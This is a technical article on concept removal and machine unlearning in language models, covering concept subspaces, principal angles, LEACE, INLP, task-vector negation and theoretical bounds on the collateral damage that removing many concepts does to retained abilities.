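# Predicting collateral damage when many concepts are removed from one model

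## Removing concepts from a model, and what counts as collateral damage

Concept removal means editing a trained neural network so that it can no longer use a chosen piece of knowledge or skill, such as how to culture a pathogen or the contents of a private file. It overlaps with the wider field of machine unlearning, which exists largely because retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted material costs too much. These edits have side effects. Removing virology may also weaken a model's knowledge of allergies, an example from Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues' *RippleBench* (2025).

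Developers seldom want to remove just one concept from a model. When they remove ten or fifty, the side effects may add up, cancel or compound, and nobody can test every combination, so there is interest in predicting the damage. Concepts and edits both correspond, at least roughly, to directions in high-dimensional spaces, and the angles between directions can be measured. If the damage followed from these angles, a developer could predict it before editing the model.

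### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the state of the computation for a token is an activation vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. This complicates removal, because a later layer can add back what an edit deleted earlier.

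Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red, or words of praise. A model encodes a concept linearly if a direction in activation space can be used both to read the concept and to change it. The component of the activation vector along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Information may be readable from the activations even though no later computation uses it, in which case deleting it would not affect the model's abilities.

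*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the strong claim that every concept has a single direction from the weak claim that some do. The strong claim has counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) allows a concept to have several. A concept subspace is therefore more useful than a single direction. It is the set of directions along which one can read or change the concept. Researchers estimate it from data, for instance by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A different layer or set of texts may give a different subspace, and so different angles between subspaces.

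### More concepts than dimensions

A space of *D* dimensions can hold at most *D* mutually perpendicular directions. If a model encodes more concepts than that, some of their directions will not be perpendicular to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of this arrangement, called superposition.

In a simple example, five concepts have directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so adjacent directions are 72 degrees apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two adjacent concepts are both present at strength 1, measuring the first concept's strength by projecting onto its direction gives 1.31. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees and comes from the second concept.

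No cleverer arrangement avoids this entirely. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the relevant bound: for *N* directions of unit length in *D* dimensions, with *N* larger than *D*, the squared cosines summed over all ordered pairs come to at least

*N*(*N* − *D*)/*D*.

The pentagon meets the bound exactly, at 7.5. In a large space, the total is spread over so many pairs that each pair's share is tiny. With 10,000 concepts in 4,000 dimensions, the average squared cosine can be as low as about 0.00015, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees. The number of directions that fit within a fixed small tolerance of perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can still work despite the remaining cross-talk as long as few concepts are present at once, and non-linear steps between layers can filter some of it out.

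In the pentagon example, deleting everything that lies along one of the five directions removes about 10% of the squared length of the two adjacent concepts and about 65% of that of the two farther ones. The four remaining concepts now lie on a single line, so deleting a second one erases them all, and two deletions have destroyed five concepts. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so the damage need not be this drastic, but the same mechanism is why people use angles to predict collateral damage.

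Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, but it is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 89 degrees between two concepts is weak evidence of how the model organises them.

### Three kinds of edit

The gentlest edit leaves the weights, the numbers that training has set, as they are. While the model runs, an extra operation deletes the component of each activation vector that lies in the concept subspace. For a single direction *u* of unit length, the activation *h* becomes

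*h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*.

This is an orthogonal projection, meaning that the part it deletes is at right angles to the part it keeps. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a widely used variant and defines a concept as removed when no linear classifier can detect it better than a rule that always gives the same answer. This holds exactly when the average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. Of the many operations that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It is generally an oblique projection, so the part it deletes is not at right angles to the part it keeps, and the angle depends on how the coordinates of the activations vary together. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a non-linear classifier or a later layer of the network may still detect the concept.

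A more invasive group of methods retrains or rewrites the weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on the unwanted material, while random labelling trains it on wrong answers. Other methods compute the new weights in one step. *GROM* (2026), for example, adds a matrix *P* to a weight matrix. *P* should yield roughly zero on the inputs to retain and a prescribed shift on the inputs to forget. Overlap is a problem here too, because *P* cannot meet both conditions if an input to forget is a weighted sum of inputs to retain. A linear map that yields zero on each of those retained inputs also yields zero on their weighted sum.

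Some methods find the concept in the activations and then change the weights. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues describe, breaks the vectors that a layer can write to the residual stream into interpretable components, reverses the sign of the components tied to the concept, and stores the altered vectors as new weights. So a weight edit can also be described in activation space, though plain fine-tuning doesn't provide such a description.

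The remaining kind of edit works by subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task (that is, train it further on a smaller dataset) and subtract the starting weights from the resulting ones. The difference is the task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start).

The vector τ has one entry for every weight in the model. Adding τ to the starting weights gives back the fine-tuned model. Negation subtracts a scaled τ instead, giving θ(start) − λτ, with the scale λ chosen on held-out data. For example, to make a model less toxic, one trains a copy to be more toxic, then subtracts the scaled τ from the original weights. *Unmerge* (2026) contrasts subtraction, which changes the model itself, with projection, which filters the model's activations each time it runs.

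Merging adds the task vectors of several fine-tuned copies of one model to their common starting point, aiming for a single model with all the skills. Merging ten skills gives θ(start) + λ(τ₁ + … + τ₁₀), and removing them by negation flips the sign to give θ(start) − λ(τ₁ + … + τ₁₀). Researchers have studied merging far more than composed negation, but in both cases task vectors at small angles to each other may interfere.

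Evidence from merging bears on how negated edits interact, but much less directly on how much harm each does alone. This follows from a second-order expansion of the model's loss on some task (its measure of error) around the starting weights. Each first-order term is proportional to a single task vector, so it changes sign between merging and negation. Each second-order term contains two task vectors as factors, either the same one twice or two different ones, so the two minus signs cancel and the term stays the same. Interactions between different task vectors appear only in the second-order terms, whereas the harm from one edit alone also includes a first-order term, which changes sign. Far from the starting weights, even the evidence about interactions may not carry over.

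Angles between task vectors are also a different quantity from angles between concept subspaces. Task vectors lie in a space with billions of dimensions and concept subspaces in a space with thousands, and neither angle determines the other.

### Ten topics out, arithmetic and translation in

Suppose a developer wants to remove ten topics, such as virology, bacterial toxins, nerve agents and phishing, from a language model. These topics are the targets. The model should keep the neighbours, which are concepts related to a target, such as immunology or the chemistry of pesticides. It should also keep the controls, which are concepts with no evident relation to any target, such as arithmetic and translation. In work on image generators, the standard example of a target is the horse, whose neighbours include the donkey. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues,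 2026) chooses neighbours by their closeness to the target in the model's activations and checks them against unrelated controls.

Collateral damage is any loss on neighbours or controls. The usual tests draw the material to retain from a general benchmark such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and report one average, which can stay high even when performance on a single subject, such as immunology, collapses. Rinberg and colleagues object that these tests don't measure losses on concepts between the target and the controls, so they plot average loss against semantic distance from the target.

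Loss here means loss relative to the model before the edit, which is the natural reference. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prefer to compare with a model retrained without the unwanted data. Their choice has some merit, because a model trained without any virology would presumably be weaker at immunology too, and it seems harsh to blame the editing method for that part of the loss. But hardly anyone can afford to retrain a sizeable language model.

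People often run together two questions about the ten removals. Do they interfere with each other? And do they, together, damage arithmetic and translation? Write *D* for the loss on translation. Interference is then the part that the single edits do not account for:

interference = *D*(all ten) − [*D*(topic 1) + … + *D*(topic 10)].

Interference can be zero even when the damage is severe. Suppose ten topics each occupy one direction, these directions are mutually perpendicular, and translation depends on a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them. Deleting one topic removes 9% of the translation direction's squared length, and deleting all ten removes 90%. The combined loss is exactly the sum of the individual losses, so there is no interference, even though translation is almost entirely lost.

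If the ten topics instead share a single direction, still at a cosine of 0.3 to translation, the first deletion removes 9% of translation's squared length and the other nine remove nothing more. Interference, measured against the sum of the single losses, is then minus 81 percentage points, yet translation is nearly intact. A developer who checked only that the ten targets were perpendicular to one another would have preferred the first model. Squared length is not accuracy, and a network may tolerate a large loss of squared length or fail after a small one.

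Removing one concept can also interfere with the removal of another. Training the model to forget phishing might bring back some of the virology that an earlier edit suppressed, even if arithmetic and translation are unaffected. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, therefore score whether one edit survives another separately from general ability, and compare the two orders of application. Order matters especially for sequential edits, because after virology is removed, the subspace that the developer estimated for bacterial toxins in the original model may no longer be the right one. Computing all ten edits jointly avoids that problem.

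### What a successful prediction would require

The candidate measures are mostly variations on principal angles, which are the successive smallest angles between two subspaces, and on an overlap score that averages those angles' squared cosines. To predict damage, a measure must be computable before the edit. Comparing the activations of the edited and original models may explain the damage very well, but it can't predict it because the comparison requires making the edit first.

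The measure also has to work on combinations that weren't used to choose it. Researchers can vary the layer, the number of dimensions per concept, the texts used to estimate them, and the way many angles are condensed into one number, and if they try enough versions, one will fit. Shi and colleagues reserve the top level of their scale of evidence for accounts that predict the outcome of interventions outside the data behind them, and the same standard suits a forecast of damage. Ten topics give 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, but these all reuse the same ten topics. Holding out some pairs therefore tests the measure only on new combinations of familiar edits. Testing whether it works for new edits requires holding out whole topics.

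Simpler factors might also predict the damage, most obviously the number of edits. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, ten removals of 50 dimensions each delete up to 500 dimensions. Deleting all 500 would remove, on average, an eighth of the squared length of a random direction. A measure of overlap with everything deleted so far rises with the number of edits, so it could correlate well with damage while carrying no information about which topics are involved. The size of the edit could also explain the damage, since a large enough change to the weights will hurt a model in almost any direction. Ilharco and colleagues control for this by comparing a task vector with a random vector of the same magnitude in every layer.

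The strongest baseline for an angle measure is the sum of the damage that each edit does alone. Computing it takes ten trial edits, compared with 1,013 to test every combination of two or more edits, and it already reflects everything about the model that the angles leave out. An angle measure that only matched this baseline would still be useful, because it would save the developer those ten trials. To show that geometry predicts interference, the measure would have to predict how the damage from combined edits differs from the sum.

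All these comparisons require edits that remove their targets equally well. A removal that barely affects its target will usually leave translation intact too, so a forecast of low damage will look accurate only because the removal was weak.

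## Linear algebra: what principal angles settle exactly

If concepts are removed by orthogonal projection, and damage means the squared length deleted from directions that should stay, linear algebra gives the exact damage without any experiment. This quantity does not directly measure accuracy, but the exact cases show which angles matter and how easily a summary of those angles can mislead.

### Principal angles and the overlap score

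One angle describes the relative orientation of two lines through the origin. Two planes need two such angles, called principal angles, and two 20-dimensional concept subspaces need 20. The first principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each later angle comes from the next closest pair, considering only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Camille Jordan introduced principal angles in 1875, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019). *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses them to compare concepts inside image classifiers.

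A floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees are a simple example of principal angles. The two planes share the line where they meet, so the first principal angle is 0. Among vectors perpendicular to that line, the closest pair is 30 degrees apart, so the second principal angle is 30 degrees.

Nobody has to search for these pairs. Let *U*_A and *U*_B be matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases of subspaces A and B, meaning sets of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span them. Any unit vector in A is *U*_A*x* for some unit vector *x*, and any unit vector in B is *U*_B*y*. The cosine of the angle between them is *x*ᵀ(*U*_Aᵀ*U*_B)*y*. The largest value this can take is, by definition, the largest singular value of the matrix in brackets, and the later pairs give the later singular values. So

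cos θᵢ = σᵢ(*U*_Aᵀ*U*_B),

a result that *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives in full. The angles don't depend on which orthonormal bases one picks. The number of zero angles is the dimension of the part that the subspaces share, and if every angle is 90 degrees the subspaces are orthogonal. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) notes that the full list describes the relative position of two subspaces completely, whereas any single angle can miss something.

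The overlap score compresses the list into one number, the average squared cosine:

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)/*k*.

For the floor and the ramp it is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875.

### Overlap as squared length lost

*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for two subspaces A and B of equal dimension *k*, removing A deletes a share of B's average squared length exactly equal to their overlap score. Deleting A from a unit vector *v* removes the part of *v* that lies in A, which has squared length ‖*U*_Aᵀ*v*‖². Over the *k* basis vectors of B, these squared lengths add up to the sum of the squared entries of *U*_Aᵀ*U*_B. That sum equals the sum of the matrix's squared singular values, which are the squared cosines of the principal angles. Dividing by *k* gives the overlap score.

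The same number determines how strongly a later layer would still detect a direction. If that layer reads *v* by projecting onto *v* itself, the reading falls from 1 by the share deleted.

When A and B have different dimensions, the loss is no longer symmetric. Suppose B is a single direction inside a ten-dimensional A. The only principal angle is 0, so the overlap score is 1. Removing A eliminates all of B, but removing B eliminates only a tenth of A's average squared length. In general, removing A eliminates a fraction of B's average squared length equal to the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles divided by the dimension of B. This asymmetry matters when a developer wants to remove a broad topic but keep a narrow skill.

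The average overlap also doesn't determine how much each direction loses. *Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices* (2026) states that if B's dimension is no larger than A's, the sines of the principal angles are the lengths that remain along B's principal directions after A is removed. With an average overlap of 0.1 between two 20-dimensional subspaces, B may lose two directions entirely and keep the other 18 intact, or it may lose a tenth of the squared length of every direction. In the first case, a skill that relies on one of the two lost directions is gone.

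Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured such overlaps in five language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each of three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression), they wrote 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, fitted a conceptor, which is a linear filter that keeps some directions more strongly than others, and took its 20 strongest directions. Averaged over layers, sentiment and depression overlapped by 0.221 to 0.332, depending on the model. Political leaning overlapped with either of them by only 0.035 to 0.182. By the identity, removing sentiment would leave 67% to 78% of depression's average squared length, and removing political leaning would leave 82% to 96% of either of the others. These percentages are calculated from the measured angles, not from running the models with the concepts deleted, and the researchers say effects on meaning need separate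 tests.

### How much overlap chance produces

Whether 0.035 is large depends on the value expected for unrelated subspaces. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in *d* dimensions sum to 1, so each averages 1/*d* if the vector points in a random direction. A *k*-dimensional subspace captures *k* of these coordinates, and removing it therefore removes *k*/*d* of a random vector's squared length on average. The same holds for every vector in a random subspace, so two random *k*-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of *k*/*d*.

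For *k* = 2 and *d* = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.0005. An overlap of 0.005 between two such subspaces would be ten times that level and very unlikely to be due to chance. But removing one concept would reduce the retained concept's squared length by only half a percent, so even an overlap well above chance can be too small to matter.

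For the 20-dimensional subspaces above, chance overlap in Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.005, so the overlap of 0.318 between sentiment and depression is roughly 65 times as large. Even the smallest overlap in the study, 0.035 in OLMo-3-7B, is about seven times chance. But comparing with chance overstates how closely the concepts are related. Activations in language models usually vary far more along some directions than others, and a method that looks for the directions of greatest variation will tend to find those whatever the topic, so two unrelated concepts can share them. A pair of real but unrelated concepts is therefore a stricter baseline than a pair of random subspaces, and the political pairs partly serve as one.

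The chance level also depends on the measure. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared addition mechanism behind questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the cosines of the principal angles without squaring them, and compared the result with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. For such pairs, the expected average is about 0.05, while the expected overlap score is about 0.004. A value of 0.05 is therefore about chance for the average cosine but more than ten times chance for the overlap score.

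### Deleting one concept after another

Let *a* and *b* be unit vectors at 60 degrees, so that their cosine is 0.5. Start with an activation equal to *b*, delete *a*, then delete *b*:

*b* → *b* − 0.5*a* → 0.25*b* − 0.5*a*.

Deleting *a* sets the coordinate along *a* to zero. Deleting *b* next changes it to 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.375, which partly undoes the first deletion. Joint removal, which deletes the plane containing both directions, leaves the coordinate at zero. Deleting *b* first also leaves it at zero in this case, because that step removes the whole activation.

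For a general cosine *c*, the coordinate comes back at −*c*(1 − *c*²). This is zero when the directions are perpendicular or identical. Its magnitude peaks at about 0.385 near 55 degrees, so the 60-degree example is close to the worst case. At 84 degrees the magnitude is still about 0.1.

The component that returns along *a* comes from the second concept, not the first. Suppose the activation is α*a* + β*b*, where α and β are the strengths of the two concepts. The first deletion removes α*a*, and nothing later can restore α. The residue after both deletions is β(0.25*b* − 0.5*a*), which depends only on the second concept. If the strengths are uncorrelated, no linear classifier can recover the first concept from the residue. More generally, once the average activation is the same with and without a concept, any further linear edit keeps the two averages equal. The second removal failed because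 deleting *a* had changed the second concept's direction from *b* to *b* − 0.5*a*, and the developer then deleted *b*. A later layer that reads along *a* would still respond to the residue as if the first concept were present with its sign reversed.

Estimating the second direction again after the first deletion fixes this. It means deleting *b* − 0.5*a* instead of *b*, which gives the same result as joint removal. Feucht and colleagues build a joint subspace in one step by concatenating and orthonormalizing the basis vectors of both subspaces, though they use it to swap information between prompts rather than delete it. A similar problem arises between layers, since an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. *LEACE* therefore fits the edit for each layer only after applying the edits to all earlier ones, and warns that edits fitted separately on the original model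 may not fully erase the concept when combined.

Joint removal can delete too much. Suppose *a* and *b* are two noisy estimates of one concept, one degree apart. The plane they span has a second dimension that reflects only the noise, and joint removal deletes all of it. Deleting the two estimates one after the other removes only about 0.03% of the squared length along that dimension. When two removed subspaces nearly coincide, someone has to decide whether the small difference between them is real.

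### Alternating projections

One can also repeat the two original deletions in turn, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on, without estimating anything again, which is called the method of alternating projections. *The Method of Alternating Projections* (Ginat, 2018) traces the main result to John von Neumann, who proved in 1949 that the repeated projections converge to a single projection onto the subspace that both deletions leave unchanged. This limit is the joint deletion. Israel Halperin extended the proof in 1962 to any finite number of projections applied in a fixed cycle.

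The angle sets the speed. For two subspaces, the largest error that can remain after *n* rounds, starting from a vector of length 1, is exactly

*c*^(2*n* − 1),

where *c* is the cosine of the Friedrichs angle. That is the smallest non-zero principal angle, as *Optimal Convergence Rates for Generalized Alternating Projections* (2017) explains. Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010), in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*, give the formula and note that two subspaces have the same Friedrichs angle as their orthogonal complements. So it makes no difference whether one measures the angle between the deleted parts or between the retained parts.

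At 60 degrees the error is at most 0.5 after one round, 0.125 after two and 0.03 after three. At 85 degrees it is below 0.09 after one round, but at 10 degrees it may still be about 0.75 after ten. Slow convergence comes from directions that almost coincide. Directions that the two concepts share exactly cause no delay, because the first deletion removes them permanently.

Ginat gives an example of dividing a string into thirds with two paperclips. Folding the right end over to the left clip and sliding the right clip to the fold makes the middle and right sections equal. The same step is then done from the left. Each fold is an orthogonal projection that removes the difference between two neighbouring section lengths, and the two removed directions are 60 degrees apart. Each round of two folds cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size. On a one-metre string, three rounds bring the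 left clip to within 1.1 centimetres of the one-third mark.

### Why pairwise angles are not enough

With three or more concepts, the pairwise angles no longer determine how many dimensions removal deletes. Three lines, each at 60 degrees to the other two, can lie in one plane, like the long diagonals of a regular hexagon, or they can point along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which span three dimensions. The pairwise angles are the same in both cases, but removing all three lines deletes two dimensions in the first case and three in the second.

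For three or more subspaces, pairwise angles don't determine the speed of convergence either. Badea and colleagues point to an earlier example showing that the error bound is not a function of the pairwise Friedrichs angles, and they define a new quantity computed from all the subspaces together. *Error Bounds for the Method of Simultaneous Projections with Infinitely Many Subspaces* (2020) says that only estimates are known for more than two subspaces. Some of these use the angle between the next subspace and the intersection of all the earlier ones. For concept removal, this means comparing each new concept with the span of all those already deleted, which is more informative than comparing it with them one at a time.

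Losses to a retained ability can add up, as they did for translation in the example of ten perpendicular topics, even when each overlap is much smaller. Suppose arithmetic depends on a direction whose squared cosine with each of 40 mutually orthogonal removed directions is 0.01. The arithmetic direction is about 84 degrees from each of them, which looks harmless, but removing all 40 takes away 40% of its squared length. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would lose about 1%.

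Overlap between the removed concepts and a retained ability increases the loss, whereas overlap among the removed concepts reduces the number of dimensions deleted. It is tempting to conclude that removing similar concepts together is always cheap, but that is false, and two removed directions are enough to show why. Let *c* be the cosine between them, and let *p* and *q* be their cosines with the retained direction. Joint removal deletes

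(*p*² + *q*² − 2*pqc*)/(1 − *c*²)

of the retained direction's squared length. Take *c* = 0.5 and let *p* and *q* both have magnitude 0.3, so that each removal alone costs 9% and the sum is 18%. If *p* and *q* are both positive, the joint loss is 12%. If one is positive and the other negative, it is 36%.

In the more harmful case, the retained direction lies close to the difference between the two removed ones. If the targets were viruses and bacteria, for example, it might be a direction that the model uses to tell them apart. Neither single removal affects it much, but removing both deletes everything in their plane, including the contrast between them. Interference is +18 percentage points in this case and −6 in the other. The overlap scores are identical in both cases because squaring the cosines removes the signs that distinguish them.

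The signs of the cosines are easy to keep. When any number of linearly independent single directions are removed, the squared length lost from a retained unit direction is *g*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*g*, where *G* is the table of signed cosines among the removed directions and *g* lists their cosines with the retained one. For larger subspaces, the simplest method is to stack all the removed bases, make them orthonormal and compute the overlap between the retained subspace and the result. This takes one matrix factorisation and accounts for every combination of angles exactly. An average of pairwise overlaps is more convenient, but it has no other advantage as a measure of squared length lost under joint removal.

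### LEACE, INLP and the choice of inner product

All the angles so far come from the ordinary dot product. Rotating both subspaces together leaves these angles unchanged, as *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) shows, but stretching the space can change them. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Dividing the first coordinate by ten, so that both coordinates vary equally, turns them into (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which lie along lines about 11 degrees apart.

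That rescaling is a simple case of whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which activations vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. LEACE is built on it. The edit subtracts the average activation μ, whitens the result with a matrix *W*, finds the part that lies in the subspace correlated with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the original activation:

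*x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ).

Here *P* is an orthogonal projection in the whitened space and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening, so the combined operation is usually oblique in the original coordinates.

An oblique projection can move the activations less than an orthogonal one because erasing a concept determines what the edit must delete, but not where the remaining part ends up. *LEACE* gives a small example. The first coordinate of an activation is +1 or −1 at random, the concept is independently +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. All linearly available information about the concept is in the difference between the average activations for its two values, which lies along the second coordinate. An orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, which moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 2. The oblique projection replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate. This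 erases the concept just as completely but moves the activations by a mean squared distance of only 1, because the first coordinate is a good estimate of what the second would have been without the concept.

With the oblique edit, angles measured before whitening also no longer determine the loss. The direction (1, 0) is perpendicular to the deleted direction (0, 1), so their overlap is zero and an orthogonal projection would leave (1, 0) unchanged, but LEACE sends it to (1, 1). After whitening, the two directions are 45 degrees apart and their overlap is 0.5, which is exactly the share of whitened squared length that (1, 0) loses. The removal identity therefore still holds for LEACE if angles are measured after whitening.

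An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. This direction generally differs from the difference between the averages, because a good classifier also corrects for other things that vary. In the example above, the best classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second and recovers the concept perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves a mixture of the first coordinate and the concept, from which a new classifier can still guess the concept correctly three times out of four. The second iteration deletes that mixture too, which leaves nothing, so INLP also destroys the first coordinate even though it held no information about the concept.

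The 2023 paper *LEACE* reported the same pattern at scale. It describes an experiment that removed 18 part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 iterations, and classifiers could still predict the labels more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so by the chance formula a random direction would lose 47% of its squared length to INLP and 2% to LEACE. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT relies on parts of speech, with performance dropping most at layer 6 under INLP and at layer 11 under LEACE. Citing earlier work by Abhinav Kumar and colleagues, the paper says that INLP does needless "collateral damage" to useful parts of the activations orthogonal to the concept, and that using it on several layers turns a model's output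 into gibberish.

In its full form, spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes the same subspace as LEACE from any given set of activations, but it does so orthogonally. Removing part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone has an error of 2.90. Deleting random subspaces of the same dimension left the error at 0.69. Some of the rise under LEACE must come from losing the part-of-speech information itself, since grammar helps to predict text. The further rise under SAL is collateral damage that could not be predicted from any angle between the deleted and retained subspaces, because both methods delete the same subspace, at least at the first layer. The choice of inner product may not explain all of this further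 rise, since SAL also omits the correction for the average activation, and the two methods' edits diverge from the second layer on.

LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as when (1, 0) became (1, 1), which an orthogonal projection never does. This matters when edits accumulate. In early tests across many layers, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. The fix was to blend in some of the orthogonal projection wherever the edit would otherwise increase the total variance. The blend still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two edits that delete the same subspace also deletes it.

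For any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them all perpendicular, so a researcher who chooses the inner product after seeing the concepts can make every overlap zero. The choice has to follow from the edit, or at least be made before the damage is known. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use the ordinary dot product throughout, but mention a "causal" inner product from Kiho Park and colleagues that connects how a model represents a concept with how one can measure and change it.

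### Other ways to compress the angles

Studies that correlate geometry with damage seldom use all the principal angles, and common summaries of them can rank the same pairs of subspaces differently. The table below compares two pairs of 20-dimensional subspaces. The first pair shares two directions exactly and is otherwise orthogonal. In the second pair, all 20 principal angles are 71.6 degrees.

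| Measure | Two shared directions | All angles equal |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average cosine | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Smallest angle | 0° | 71.6° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 71.6° |
| Scaled Grassmann distance | 85.4° | 71.6° |

The first pair is closer together by the smallest angle but further apart by every other measure except the overlap score. The smallest angle depends only on the most exposed direction, so it can't distinguish one shared direction from twenty. It is useful as a warning that some direction may be at risk. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) recommends the largest angle as a measure of distance between subspaces of equal dimension, but that angle depends only on the direction that differs most, so it doesn't reflect what else the subspaces share.

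The Grassmann distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles. Vielhaben and colleagues divide it by the square root of the smaller dimension so that concepts of different sizes are comparable. It takes every angle into account, but the angles are not proportional to the squared length lost. Moving an angle from 90 to 80 degrees increases the loss along that direction by 3% of the squared length, while moving it from 50 to 40 degrees increases the loss by 17%. The Grassmann distance does not reflect this difference, and the average cosine distorts it by giving small overlaps too much weight.

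The overlap score gets squared length right, but it treats all directions within a subspace as equally important. A singular-value-weighted overlap corrects for this by weighting each direction of the retained concept by how much the activations vary along it. If λⱼ is the variance along the retained concept's *j*-th principal axis *v*ⱼ, the weighted overlap is

Σⱼ λⱼ‖*U*_Aᵀ*v*ⱼ‖² / Σⱼ λⱼ,

which is exactly the share of the concept's variance that removing A deletes. Suppose two of 20 axes carry 90% of the variance and A contains just those two. The plain overlap is 0.1 and the weighted overlap is 0.9. The weights come from a particular set of texts, however, and they ignore how the model uses each direction. A direction along which activations barely vary can still decide the output if later layers amplify it.

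## Theoretical models that turn overlap into a damage estimate

Predicting an edited model's mistakes from the squared length the edit deletes requires assumptions about how a network learns or computes. Several theorists have derived formulas in which damage depends on the angles between subspaces. Depending on the formula, damage increases with overlap, decreases with it, or peaks at about 45 degrees.

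Most of these models come from research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Training on a new task often destroys earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining a model to suppress virology is also a new task, and the collateral damage is whatever else the model forgets. But the goal in continual learning is usually to find weights that work for all the tasks, whereas removal deliberately makes the model worse at something, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

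### Models in which overlap does harm

Das and Jena (2026), in *DSCA*, describe a method for making many corrections to a model that handles both images and text. It gives every concept its own subspace of the activations, and each correction adds a vector lying in the subspace of the concept concerned. Let ε be the largest overlap between any two subspaces, and Γ the combined length of all the added vectors. Within any one concept's subspace, the edits to other concepts then move the activation by at most

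Γ√ε.

The bound follows from summing over the edits, because an edit of length ℓ in one subspace has a component of at most ℓ√ε in another. ε is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, while the overlap score is their average, so ε is 128 times the overlap score for the 128-dimensional subspaces in *DSCA*.

Deleting a component is the same as adding its negative, so the bound also covers removal by projection, as long as all the deletions are computed from the same activation. If ten removals each delete a component of length 0.3 from a unit-length activation, Γ is 3. With ε at 0.003, the ten removals together can move a retained concept by at most 0.16.

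Das and Jena report a mean overlap of about 0.003 throughout 1,000 edits to LLaVA-1.5-7B. They fitted each subspace only to what the earlier subspaces had left unexplained, and without that step the overlap drifted above 0.1. But LLaVA's language model has 4,096 dimensions, enough for only 32 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 128 dimensions. With 50 such subspaces, the average ε can't be below about 1.47, however they are arranged. The bound is then at least 1.2Γ, which is more movement than the edits contain.

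The proof also has a gap. The method multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a number between 0 and 1 before adding it, and the proof assumes that the result still lies in the concept's subspace, which is generally false. Suppose one concept occupies the direction (1, 1) and another the direction (1, −1), so their overlap is zero. Multipliers of 1 and 0 turn an edit along (1, 1) into one along (1, 0), which has a component in the other concept's subspace half as long as the original edit. Under the bound, that component should be zero.

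In Das and Jena's measurements, forgetting rose almost linearly with mean overlap (correlation 0.94). They present this as support for the bound, but the bound, Γ√ε, follows a square root and limits how far activations move, not how much accuracy is lost. The measurements would be consistent with the bound if accuracy fell with the square of the movement, since squaring Γ√ε gives Γ²ε, which is linear in ε. That is plausible for small movements, but it is an extra assumption.

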